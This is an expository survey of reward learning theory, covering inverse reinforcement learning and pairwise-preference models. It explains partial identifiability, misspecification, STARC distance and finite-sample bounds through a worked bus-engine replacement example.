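# Reward learning beyond infinite data: finite samples, wrong models of people, and the inductive biases of learners

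## Learning a reward from behaviour, and what it means to assume infinite data

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what a person wants from what the person does or chooses. These methods produce a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome of each action, with higher numbers for outcomes the person wants more. A computer can then search for behaviour that scores well. For some tasks, an engineer can write the reward function by hand. In chess, for example, a win can count as 1 and a loss as −1. Cleaning a table or driving considerately has no equally obvious score, so it is easier to learn the reward from people.

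Inverse reinforcement learning, the oldest branch of the field, learns a reward from recorded behaviour and dates back to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. Economists had worked on much the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice (Rawat and Rust, 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of comes from Google Maps, where researchers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. A newer branch learns from people's choices between two options, and developers of language models rely on it heavily.

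All of these methods learn from limited data, produced by people who only roughly behave as the model assumes. In much of the theory, researchers instead assume unlimited data from people who fit the model exactly, and work out what that data would still leave undecided about the reward.

### A bus engine with two states

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) uses a bus engine replacement problem throughout because a reader can check it by hand. In each period, the engine has either low or high mileage, and a maintenance manager either keeps or replaces it. Keeping a low-mileage engine earns 1, and with probability one half the engine has high mileage in the next period. Keeping a high-mileage engine earns 0.2, and the mileage stays high. Replacing the engine costs 0.5 in either state and guarantees low mileage in the next period.

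The reward function R(s, a, s′) gives the amounts earned and paid, which in general can depend on the state, the action and the next state. The transition function gives the probabilities of moving between states. A discount factor γ, here 0.9, multiplies a reward once for every period of delay, so earnings two periods away count for 0.81 of their face value. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and its value is the discounted total reward it yields on average.

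The best policy here is to keep at low mileage and replace at high mileage. Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. At low mileage, Q* is 5.34 for keeping and 4.31 for replacing. At high mileage, it is 4.31 for replacing and 4.08 for keeping, so a mistake there loses much less value.

Regret is the value lost by following some policy instead of the best one, measured by the true reward. A manager who never replaces the engine gets 3.45 from a low-mileage start, a regret of 1.89. Regret is a better measure of a learnt reward than numerical error, because a numerical error doesn't always change which policy looks best. Suppose a learner gets every number right except the replacement cost, which is truly 0.5. If it estimates 1.0, the best policy under the mistaken reward is still the right one, and the regret is zero. If it estimates 1.5, never replacing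 looks best, and the regret is 1.89.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that two rewards can be numerically far apart and still rank all policies identically, or be very close and rank them in opposite orders. They also distrust accuracy on a held-out test set, because a policy that optimises the learnt reward moves into situations the test set may not cover.

### Two kinds of data

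A demonstration is a record of someone acting. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) represents the data as a fixed log of N entries, each with a state, the action taken and the next state. The log omits the rewards, which is why the problem is called "inverse". In the engine example, the log is a maintenance record that lists mileage and replacements but not costs.

A pairwise comparison records which of two options a person preferred. The options may be two stretches of behaviour or two responses from a language model to the same prompt. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) summarises the standard recipe for language models. Developers first use such comparisons to train a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce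 responses that score highly.

Neither kind of data contains a reward, so to infer one, the learner needs an assumption about how a person's reward produces their behaviour. For demonstrations, this assumption is called the demonstrator model, or the behavioural model in many papers.

### Three models of a demonstrator

Most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms use one of three demonstrator models, which Skalse and Abate (2024) call standard in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

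The simplest model assumes the demonstrator acts optimally, taking only actions with the highest Q* in each state. An optimal policy generally picks a single action in each state, as Rawat and Rust point out, so the model cannot account for real logs in which two managers face the same mileage and choose differently.

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes every action sometimes and better actions more often:

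P(a | s) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q*(s, b))

The sum runs over all available actions b. The number β, greater than zero, sets how strongly the demonstrator favours better actions. When β is near zero the choice is almost random, and when β is large it is almost always optimal. The demonstrator makes worse mistakes less often. With β = 1, the manager keeps a low-mileage engine 74 percent of the time but replaces a high-mileage one only 56 percent of the time, because the two actions differ less in value when mileage is high.

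The third model, maximum causal entropy, changes the goal itself. The demonstrator maximises expected discounted reward plus a bonus for randomness:

E[ Σ_t γ^t ( R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) + α H(π(s_t)) ) ]

Here H is the entropy of the action probabilities, which is highest when all actions are equally likely, and α > 0 is the weight of the bonus. In a single state, the demonstrator chooses probabilities q(a) to maximise Σ_a q(a) Q(s, a) + α H(q). At the maximum, Q(s, a) − α log q(a) must be the same for every action, and so q(a) is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α). That is the Boltzmann formula again with 1/α in place of β, except that the Q inside it is different. It is a "soft" Q, which satisfies

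Q_soft(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ α log Σ_b exp(Q_soft(s′, b)/α) ]

The Boltzmann-rational manager can make a mistake now but values each action as if every later choice will be perfect. The maximum-entropy manager accounts for the randomness in later choices. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller choosing between a direct train and a slightly faster route with several connections. A traveller who knows they might miss a connection may sensibly take the direct train.

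*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) gives another motivation. Among all policies that match certain statistics of the observed behaviour, the learner picks the most random one, as the least biased explanation. "Causal" means that each action depends only on the past.

The two noisy models look alike on paper. For the engine, with α and β both equal to 1, they give these policies:

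| Demonstrator model | Keeps at low mileage | Replaces at high mileage |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 100% | 100% |
| Boltzmann-rational | 74% | 56% |
| Maximum causal entropy | 76% | 49% |

At high mileage, one of the two noisy managers replaces the engine more than half the time and the other less than half. Replacement provides a low-mileage engine, which is worth 1.03 more than a high-mileage one to a manager who will act perfectly from then on, but only 0.73 more to a manager who will keep randomising and receives the bonus for it.

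Economists usually explain the noise differently. They assume that the manager always picks the best action, but that each action's payoff includes a random shock only the manager can see. Kang proves that if these shocks follow a Gumbel distribution with mean zero and the matching scale, the choice probabilities are exactly the maximum-entropy ones. An observer therefore cannot distinguish the two explanations using any log of states and actions.

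### The Bradley–Terry model

For comparisons the standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Given a prompt x and two responses y₁ and y₂, it sets

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / ( exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)) ) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a coin flip, a difference of 1 gives 73 percent, and a difference of 3 gives 95 percent. When the options are stretches of behaviour, the discounted total of reward along each stretch takes the place of r.

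In one three-period history, the manager keeps a high-mileage engine throughout, for a total reward of 0.54. In another, the manager replaces it immediately and the new engine stays at low mileage for both remaining periods, for a total reward of 1.21. A Bradley–Terry judge prefers the second history about 66 percent of the time.

To train a reward model, developers choose the network's parameters to maximise the probability of the recorded choices, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the strong assumptions behind the formula: preferences are transitive, a single number captures them, only the difference between two rewards matters, and judgements are independent across pairs, with no effects from individual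 annotators. Real judgements often violate these assumptions, and the reward that the fit converges to then depends on which pairs people compared.

### The infinite-data idealisation

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, gave the idealisation a compact form. Let R* be the true reward. Treat the data source as a function f that takes a reward function and returns data. The learner observes f(R*), complete and without noise, and returns some reward R that satisfies

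f(R) = f(R*).

For demonstrations, f(R*) is the demonstrator's entire policy, meaning the exact probability of every action in every state. For comparisons, it is the exact probability of each possible preference. The demonstrator may still behave randomly, but the learner knows the probabilities exactly. Skalse and Abate use the same set-up and describe it as a model of what a learning algorithm converges to in the limit of infinite data. They also assume that there are finitely many states and actions and that every state is reachable.

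Every reward that satisfies the equation is a compatible reward, and there are usually many. With infinite data, the maintenance book reduces to two numbers, the probability of keeping at low mileage and the probability of replacing at high mileage. These are too few to determine the four entries in the reward table. Rawat and Rust use a similar count to show why behaviour cannot determine its causes without further restrictions. When several rewards remain compatible even with infinite data, the reward is only partially identifiable.

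The equation leaves out much of what learners face in practice. Real learners estimate probabilities from samples. If the manager's true replacement rate at high mileage is 56 percent, the rate in forty recorded decisions could easily be anywhere from 40 to 71 percent, a range that includes the rates of both noisy models in the table. Real logs also have little or no data on states the demonstrator rarely enters, whereas f(R*) includes the demonstrator's policy in those states too. For example, the logs of a driver who never skids don't show how that driver would recover from a skid.

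The same f appears on both sides of the equation, so the learner's model of how rewards turn into behaviour is exactly right. The equation requires only *some* compatible reward and does not determine which one a particular algorithm will return.

### Four sources of error

A learnt reward can therefore be wrong because of sampling error, a wrong model, irreducible ambiguity, or the learner's choice among compatible rewards. Collecting more data affects each of these differently.

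Sampling error is the gap between the frequencies in a finite log and the true probabilities. More data reduce it if they cover the states and pairs that matter. A longer log from the same demonstrator does little to reduce the error at a state the demonstrator avoids. That would require starting the demonstrator in that state or asking a different question.

A model is wrong, or misspecified, when the data come from some function g but the learner assumes f. With unlimited data, the learner then returns a reward R with f(R) = g(R*), and more data only make it more confident in the same answer. Even a mismatch that looks small can lead to a bad policy. Suppose the manager follows the maximum-entropy model in the table, but the learner assumes the manager is Boltzmann-rational. The learner sees that the manager replaces a high-mileage engine slightly less than half the time and concludes that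 keeping it is the better action. Under every reward the learner could return, the best policy is never to replace the engine, which has a regret of 1.89. This regret comes entirely from the wrong model, since the example has no sampling error.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) distinguishes this behavioural misspecification from statistical misspecification, in which the learner's class of functions is too limited to represent the right answer. More data cannot fix statistical misspecification either, though a richer class of functions might.

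Irreducible ambiguity remains even when the model is right and the data are perfect. Suppose the learner knows that the manager is optimal and knows every reward except the replacement cost. Any cost from zero up to about 1.1 produces the same behaviour, so no number of further entries in the maintenance book would narrow the range. Another kind of data might narrow it, and so might behaviour in an environment with different transitions. The ambiguity is harmless to a company that only wants a replacement schedule for the same buses, since every cost in the range leads to the same schedule. It is more likely to matter to a company about to change its engines or routes.

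An algorithm has to select one reward from all those compatible with the data. Its inductive bias is whatever makes it return one compatible reward rather than another, such as a prior, a penalty on large parameters, the architecture of a network, or the point where training started. Rawat gives an example from a related problem, in which the log does record rewards and the algorithm has to estimate action values. The log contains forty entries for each of three state-action pairs and none for replacing at high mileage. One standard algorithm valued the missing pair at 0 and another at −2.78, while the true value was 4.31. Both estimates came from the penalties built into the algorithms. More data help with selection only by shrinking the set of compatible rewards. Once only irreducible ambiguity is left, the inductive bias determines which of the remaining rewards the algorithm returns.

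In a real project these errors occur together. The engineer sees one learnt reward and perhaps some bad behaviour, but not which errors caused the regret.

### Why theorists assume infinite data anyway

One reason is that limits found under this idealisation apply to every algorithm. If f gives the same output for two rewards, no estimator can tell them apart, however much data from f it has. Rawat therefore calls identification a logical property of the model rather than a statistical one. Skalse and Abate likewise analyse demonstrator models instead of particular algorithms, so their results apply to any algorithm built on the same model.

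Assuming infinite data also makes the mathematics tractable, because it turns a statistical question into one about which rewards the function f maps to the same output. Theorists can then compare two data sources by checking which one makes fewer rewards indistinguishable. They can also test whether the ambiguity matters for a given purpose by checking whether all compatible rewards lead to the same result, such as the same best policy. Many earlier researchers dealt with ambiguity by adding assumptions until only one reward was left. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues instead described the ambiguity that remains under the assumptions a practitioner is willing to make.

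Theorems about what perfect data cannot reveal also hold for finite data. If perfect data from f cannot separate two rewards, forty entries from the same source cannot either. A theorem that perfect data are enough to find the best policy is much less useful in practice, because it leaves open how many entries the learner needs and what happens when the manager does not follow f.

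## Infinite-data theorems: what perfect data leave undetermined

The oldest theorem on this subject comes from the paper that started the field. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described every reward function under which a given policy is optimal. They assumed that the reward depends only on the current state. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of university lecture slides, derives their condition in a few lines. An optimal action has the highest Q-value in its state. When the reward depends only on the state, every action there earns the same immediate amount, which cancels, so only the places the actions lead to matter:

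Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a\*) V(s′) ≥ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every state s and action a

Here P is the transition function, a\* is the observed action in state s, and V(s) is the value of following the observed policy from s.

A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies these inequalities, and for the bus engine only constant rewards do. The manager keeps a low-mileage engine, which risks high mileage, so high mileage must be worth at least as much as low. The manager also replaces a high-mileage engine, which guarantees low mileage, so low mileage must be worth at least as much as high. The two values must therefore be equal, and so must the two rewards. Because a reward that depends only on mileage cannot include a replacement cost, it can explain these choices only if no outcome matters to the manager.

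More often, too many rewards fit the observed policy. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls this "degeneracy" and suggests using a linear program to find the reward that separates the observed policy from other policies by the widest margin. This is an explicit inductive bias, added because the data alone don't determine the reward.

### One free number per state

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, asked the same question about a maximum-entropy demonstrator and got a much tighter answer. An optimal policy reveals only which action is best, whereas this demonstrator's action probabilities also show by how much. Cao and colleagues let the reward depend on the state and the action, and proved that the compatible rewards are exactly

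R(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

where π is the observed policy and v assigns any number at all to each state. Each choice of v gives one reward, and v then turns out to be the demonstrator's own value function under that reward. The policy therefore fixes everything except the values of the states.

Counting unknowns, as in the earlier engine example, gives the same result in general. With n states and k actions, the reward table has nk entries. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n degrees of freedom in the reward.

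Setting v to zero gives a reward that is easy to compute, since it is just the logarithm of the observed probabilities (with α = 1):

| | Keep at low | Replace at low | Keep at high | Replace at high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Reward with v = 0 | −0.27 | −1.44 | −0.67 | −0.72 |

A maximum-entropy manager behaves identically under both rewards. Under the second, every state is worth the same, so the future has no effect on the manager's choices. This reward describes someone who considers only the present and happens to like whatever the real manager does for long-term reasons. Cao and colleagues point out that many earlier maximum-entropy methods tacitly assume such a short-sighted demonstrator.

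Either row is enough to imitate the manager on the same buses. Cao and colleagues wanted to predict behaviour after conditions change. They cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that patterns fitted to people's decisions break down when policy changes, because people then decide differently. Observing the same demonstrator under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to an added constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the condition under which this fails, which is that adjusting the reward with one set of state values in the first environment can give the same new reward as adjusting it with another set in the second. In the engine example, with two different discount factors, the only such adjustments add a constant, so observing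 the manager at γ = 0.9 and again at γ = 0.8 would reveal the whole table up to that constant.

### Changes that leave the ranking of policies alone

Skalse and colleagues let the reward depend on the next state as well, which reveals a kind of ambiguity that the formula above cannot express. They describe ambiguity using transformations that change the reward without changing the data, three of which matter most.

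Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, gives each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and sets

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along any path, the potential added on entering a state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it, which comes one period later and so is discounted once more. The infinite sum reduces to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, so every policy that starts there loses the same amount.

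Successor redistribution moves reward between possible next states while keeping the average:

Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) R′(s, a, s′) = Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) R(s, a, s′).

It also allows any reward on transitions that never happen. Positive scaling sets R′ = cR for some c > 0, which changes the units of reward.

For the engine, take a potential of 1 at low mileage and 3 at high. Keeping an engine now earns 2.7 in the period when its mileage turns high, and replacing a high-mileage engine costs 2.6, so the table looks as if the manager enjoys wear. For redistribution, let keeping a low-mileage engine earn 3 if the mileage stays low and −1 if it rises, instead of 1 either way. For scaling, multiply everything by ten. From a low-mileage start, the policies have these values:

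| Reward | Keep at low, replace at high | Never replace | Always replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.34 | 3.45 | −5.00 |
| After potential shaping | 4.34 | 2.45 | −6.00 |
| After successor redistribution | 5.34 | 3.45 | −5.00 |
| After scaling by ten | 53.4 | 34.5 | −50.0 |

Shaping, redistribution and positive scaling never change how a reward ranks policies, including policies that randomise. Skalse and Abate also proved the converse, that if two rewards rank all policies identically in a given environment, some combination of these transformations turns one into the other.

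### What each data source determines

Perfect data from either a Boltzmann-rational or a maximum-entropy policy determine the reward only up to potential shaping and successor redistribution. Shaping lowers the Q-value of every action in a state s by the same amount, Φ(s), which doesn't affect either policy because the action probabilities depend only on differences between Q-values. Redistribution doesn't change the Q-values. If the learner knows that β = 1, it can detect the scale of the rewards, because a manager whose rewards are ten times larger replaces high-mileage engines 91 percent of the time instead of 56.

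An optimal demonstrator's behaviour is compatible with far more reward functions. The value of each state can be chosen freely, as long as the optimal actions earn exactly the reward that produces those values and every other action earns too little to reach them. Skalse and colleagues call such a change of reward an optimality-preserving transformation. Shaping, redistribution and scaling are special cases.

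They treated comparisons in the same way, with "histories" running from a starting state onwards forever and "stretches" being finite pieces of any length:

| Data source, in unlimited supply | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy policy | Potential shaping; successor redistribution |
| Optimal policy showing every optimal action | Any optimality-preserving transformation |
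| Exact total reward of each history | Shaping with zero potential at the start; rewards on unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of histories | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states; rewards on unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of stretches | Only rewards on impossible transitions |
| Noiseless comparisons of histories | At least shaping with equal starting potential, positive scaling and rewards on unreachable transitions |
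| Noiseless comparisons of stretches | At least positive scaling and rewards on impossible transitions; in some environments much more |

The noise in these comparisons follows the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to total reward, and it makes the data more informative. If a judge prefers one maintenance history to another 66 percent of the time, the learner can use the formula to infer that their rewards differ by about two thirds of a unit. A judge who never errs would reveal only which history is better. Short stretches are especially informative, because the learner can compare a single transition with an empty stretch, which has zero reward, and so infer the transition's reward.

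The missing sizes matter when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose an episode consists of one choice between a safe option, which gives a reward of 1, and a risky option, which gives 3 or 0 with equal probability. The risky option averages 1.5, so it is better. If the 3 were 1.5 instead, an error-free judge would still rank the outcomes in the same order, but the risky option would average only 0.75 and the safe one would be better. The learner therefore can't work out which option to take from any number of error-free comparisons between outcomes.

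Skalse and colleagues stress that learning the sizes of reward differences depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. The learner needs the precise probability of each preference, which requires many judgements of the same pair. Errors must also become less likely as the difference in reward grows, in exactly the way the formula assumes. If people made many other kinds of mistake, the learner could not infer these sizes.

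### When a use of the reward tolerates the ambiguity

An engineer rarely needs the true reward itself. Let f stand for the data source, as before, and let g stand for whatever the engineer will compute from the learnt reward, such as a best policy. The use g tolerates the ambiguity of f if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for all rewards R₁ and R₂. In words, whenever the data cannot separate two rewards, the engineer gets the same result from both.

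The same relation orders data sources. If any two rewards that produce the same data from source f also produce the same data from source h, then f is at least as informative as h. Anything computed from a data source is at least as ambiguous as the source itself, so processing cannot recover lost information. Combining two sources can help, provided that each distinguishes some rewards that the other does not.

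Nearly all the ambiguity in the table above does not matter for computing a best policy for the same environment. Skalse and colleagues identify noiseless comparisons as the exception, for the reason the gamble illustrates. Data from an optimal demonstrator also fail to determine the full set of optimal policies if two actions are equally good and the demonstrator always takes only one of them.

Ranking suboptimal policies correctly is more demanding than identifying the best one. Suppose the optimal manager's true rewards are the ones in the earlier table, but the learner returns 1 for keeping at low mileage, 0.3 for replacing at low, −10 for keeping at high and 0 for replacing at high. Both rewards give the same best policy, but they rank two other policies in opposite orders. Never replacing is worth 3.45 and always replacing is worth −5 under the true reward, while under the learnt one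 they are worth −80 and 3. Skalse and colleagues note that practical training methods often stop short of the best policy, so an engineer has reason to care about the whole ranking.

### STARC distance

A yes-or-no test of tolerance does not distinguish a slightly wrong ranking from a completely reversed one. STARC (standardised reward comparison) measures how far apart two rankings are.

Each reward function is a point in a space with one dimension for every combination of state, action and next state. The engine has two states and two actions, so its space has eight dimensions. Potential shaping and successor redistribution move a point in directions that don't affect the ranking of policies. The first step in computing the distance removes those directions. This leaves two dimensions for the engine and, in general, as many as the number of states times one less than the number of actions.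 The second step removes scale by moving every point to distance 1 from the origin, except for rewards that value all policies equally, which are at the origin. The other engine rewards now lie on a circle. Skalse and Abate's standard version of the distance is half the length of the straight line between two such points. It is 0 for rewards that rank policies identically and 1 for rewards that rank them in opposite orders.

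The angle between the points matters because a reward's direction determines which policy is best. Each policy can be described by a list of how often it makes each transition, with later transitions discounted. The policy's value is the sum of these entries, each multiplied by the reward for that transition. If we treat each list as a point, the policies form a solid shape, and the best policy is the point furthest in the reward's direction. Directions a few degrees apart lead to nearby parts of the shape, while opposite directions lead to opposite ends.

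Skalse and Abate turned this picture into a bound. Suppose the learnt reward rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁. The true value lost by switching from π₁ to π₂ is then at most

U × (best true value − worst true value) × distance

for some constant U that depends on the environment. A matching lower bound guarantees that whenever the distance is large, there is some switch that the learnt reward approves and that loses a lot. Any other measure with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

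In the engine example, a learnt replacement cost of 1.0 instead of 0.5 is at a STARC distance of 0.10 from the truth, and a cost of 1.5 is at 0.15. The first mistake caused no regret, while the second caused 1.89, which is 18 percent of the gap between the best and worst policies. STARC cannot be used to predict such a jump at the best policy, because it bounds the loss from the worst switch between any two policies.

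Skalse and Abate used this measure to compare demonstrators in the training environment, the one that produced the data. For Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy demonstrators, any two compatible rewards are at distance zero, so the infinitely many compatible rewards all rank policies the same way. For optimal demonstrators, some compatible rewards are at a distance greater than zero unless there is only one state and two actions. Skalse and Abate expect the largest distance to be "quite large" in typical cases, but they did not calculate it because it depends on the environment and is hard to work out. It can be calculated for the two-state engine, where the rewards that make the manager's policy the only optimal one span an arc of about 104 degrees, so two of them can be almost 0.79 apart. The learnt reward in the last example, which gives −10 for keeping at high mileage, is 0.70 from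 the true reward.

### A slippery floor and a dry one

Distance zero in the training environment is a strong guarantee, but it does not extend to other environments. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a square grid whose edges wrap around, so that an agent walking off the right side reappears on the left. The agent can try to move up, down, left or right. In the training environment the floor is slippery, so an agent that tries to move right lands one square to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third. The other three moves slip the same way. In the new environment the floor is dry, and every move goes where the agent intended.

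The following pair of rewards has the properties they describe:

| Where the agent lands | R₁ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | +1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right, up or down | +1 | +2 |
| Straight left | −1 | +1 |
| Diagonally left, up or down | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery floor, a step to the right earns 1 on average under either reward, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. A step to the left earns −1, and a step up or down earns 0. The rewards differ only by successor redistribution, so an optimal, Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy agent would behave identically under both. On the dry floor, the agent never lands on a diagonal. A step to the right then earns 1 under R₁ and −1 under R₂, and the two rewards are exact opposites. If R₁ is the true reward and the learner returns R₂, an agent trained with R₂ on the dry floor will walk left forever. With a discount factor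 of 0.9, its true return is −10, the worst possible, while the best possible is +10.

A change much smaller than the one from slippery to dry can also do serious harm. Skalse and Abate proved that if the transition probabilities differ at all, even in a single state and by a tiny amount, the compatible rewards reach the maximum distance of 1 in the new environment, whatever policy the learner observed.

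For example, suppose the buses move to a hillier route, where a low-mileage engine turns high-mileage 51 percent of the time instead of 50. Consider a reward that gives 301 for keeping a low-mileage engine when its mileage stays low and −299 when it rises. This reward averages 1 on the old route, so it fits the manager's records perfectly, but it averages −5 on the new one. The best policy under it is now to replace low-mileage engines and keep high-mileage ones, which is wrong in both states. A small change in probability can have this effect because redistribution can make the rewards for individual outcomes arbitrarily large.

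A sensible learner probably wouldn't explain a maintenance log with rewards of 301 and −299, but the protection would then come from its inductive bias, not from the data. Theorems about how learners choose are needed to establish whether that protection is reliable. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the allowed rewards can avoid some of their negative results, but this helps only if the true reward is in the restricted set.

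Another way to avoid this problem is to forbid rewards that depend on the next state, as Cao and colleagues did. This rules out redistribution, which shifts reward between possible next states. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the strength of their transfer result depends on allowing next-state rewards. But people often care about where an action leads. A reward for "stepping right" that averages over the possible landings is correct for one floor only. If the agent really cares about diagonals, the restriction builds an error into the learnt reward before the floor changes.

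Changing the discount factor causes the same problem through potential shaping. In Skalse and Abate's example, an agent can go from a first state to a last one directly or through a stop in between. Suppose we add γX to the reward for reaching the stop and subtract X from the reward for leaving it. At the original discount factor γ, the two changes cancel. At another discount factor γ′, they change the detour's return by (γ − γ′)X, and a large enough X reverses the choice of route. With γ = 0.9, γ′ = 0.95 and X = 100, the detour's return falls by 5. Misjudging the discount factor or the transitions during training has different consequences, which the theory of wrong models covers.

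In the grid, observing the agent on both floors would show whether its reward is R₁ or R₂. An agent with R₁ heads right on both floors, while one with R₂ heads right on the slippery floor and left on the dry one. Skalse and colleagues suggest using data from more than one environment in general, because most data sources within a single environment leave similar ambiguities, so combining them helps little.

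### What carries over to finite data

If perfect data cannot separate two rewards, no finite log can either, and the grid shows how large an error this forces. Suppose the learner has a log of n steps from the slippery floor. R₁ and R₂ give every possible log the same probability, so the learner's answer has the same distribution under both. On the dry floor the two rewards are at distance 1, and by the triangle inequality no answer can be closer than 0.5 to both. For at least one of the two rewards, the learner's answer is therefore at least 0.5 from the truth with probability at least one half. A prior that favours R₁ only determines which reward gets the large error. The bound doesn't depend on n, so it applies to every learner with a finite log.

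The floor concerns only the worst case, so someone who knows that R₂ is very unlikely may reasonably accept the risk. It also assumes that the data come from the source f, which produces the same data under R₁ and R₂. Real people might behave slightly differently under the two in some way that f leaves out. Their data would then contain information that distinguishes R₁ from R₂, but a learner built on f could not use it.

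The positive result is much more fragile, because a Boltzmann-rational manager's choices identify the ranking of all policies only if their probabilities are known exactly. At high mileage this manager replaces the engine 56 percent of the time. An observer would need about 300 decisions at high mileage to be reasonably confident that the true rate is above one half, and so that replacing is the better action. If all the rewards are divided by 100, the rate falls to 50.06 percent and the observer needs about three million decisions. Skalse and Abate's theorem gives a distance of zero for both managers, because dividing the rewards by 100 doesn't change which rewards the data can separate.

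They write that their analysis of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) "primarily concerns the asymptotic behaviour of IRL algorithms, in the limit of infinite data", and they leave finite data to further work. Skalse and colleagues attach the same caveat to their comparison of data sources. They add that measuring the information in data sets of different sizes would let practitioners find the source that needs the fewest samples.

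That source is not necessarily the best one with unlimited data. In the infinite-data ordering, the Boltzmann-rational manager is strictly more informative than the optimal one. But if the learner knows that the manager is optimal and never faces a tie, a single record at each mileage reveals the best policy. With forty records at high mileage from the Boltzmann-rational manager, there is nearly a one in five chance that the log contains more keeping than replacing. A learner that treated those frequencies as the manager's true choice probabilities would then conclude that never replacing the engine is best, and would incur the full regret of 1.89.

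## Finite-sample theorems: how many demonstrations it takes

Several rewards usually fit even perfect data, so theorists switched from estimating a single reward to estimating the whole set of compatible rewards, often called the feasible set. Perfect data determine this set, so we can ask how many samples a learner needs to estimate it well.

The learner has to estimate how the demonstrator acts and how the environment responds, and the environment matters even when the demonstrator's policy is certain. Suppose a bus company knows its manager's schedule and knows that the schedule is optimal. It also knows every number in the engine example except the replacement cost and the probability p that a low-mileage engine turns high-mileage in one period. The schedule is then optimal for any cost from zero up to

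(0.7 − 0.18p) / (0.1 + 0.9p),

which is 1.11 at the true p of one half. In forty periods of keeping a low-mileage engine, the observed rate of wear could easily be anywhere from 35 to 65 percent, which puts the estimated limit anywhere between 1.53 and 0.85. With 4,000 periods, the limit would probably fall between 1.08 and 1.14. A hundred times more data make the estimate about ten times sharper.

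At the unlucky end of the forty-period range, the company would accept a replacement cost of 1.5 as compatible. If it later learned the true rate of wear and optimised for that cost, the regret would again be 1.89.

### What counts as a good estimate

*Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) defined what it means to estimate the set well. The tasks last H steps and have S states and A actions, and the demonstrator is optimal. Rewards lie between −1 and 1 and may change from step to step. The learner estimates the transition probabilities and the demonstrator's policy, then treats both estimates as exact. Its estimated set contains every reward that makes the estimated policy optimal in the estimated environment.

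They compare this set with the true one using the Hausdorff distance. Two sets are within ε of each other if every reward in either one has a partner in the other that differs from it by at most ε in every entry. For instance, the costs from 0 to 1.11 and the costs from 0 to 1.53 form two sets that are 0.42 apart. An algorithm is accurate to ε with confidence 1 − δ if, in every task,

P( distance between estimated set and true set ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

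This kind of closeness also limits regret. If two rewards differ by at most ε at each step, swapping one for the other can lower the best policy's value by up to Hε and raise another policy's value by up to Hε. Optimising the wrong reward therefore causes regret of at most 2Hε.

However, the guarantee covers the whole set of compatible rewards, and the true reward is only one of them. A reward of zero everywhere belongs to every such set, so a learner could estimate the set perfectly and still return the zero reward, which is useless to the engineer. Metelli and colleagues leave open how their guarantee relates to the single reward an algorithm selects.

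### A lower bound and where it comes from

The learner in their analysis has a generative model, a simulator it can query at will. In each query, the learner names a state, an action and a step, and receives a sampled next state and an action the demonstrator would take in the named state. For the buses, the company would be able, as often as it liked, to set any engine to any mileage, try either action, and ask the manager for a decision.

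Even with this much freedom, some tasks require on average at least

(1/1024) × (H³SA / ε²) × ( ½ log(1/δ) + S/5 )

queries, provided that H is at least 12, S at least 9, A at least 2 and δ at most 1/32. Without the constants, the bound is of order H³SA/ε² · (log(1/δ) + S).

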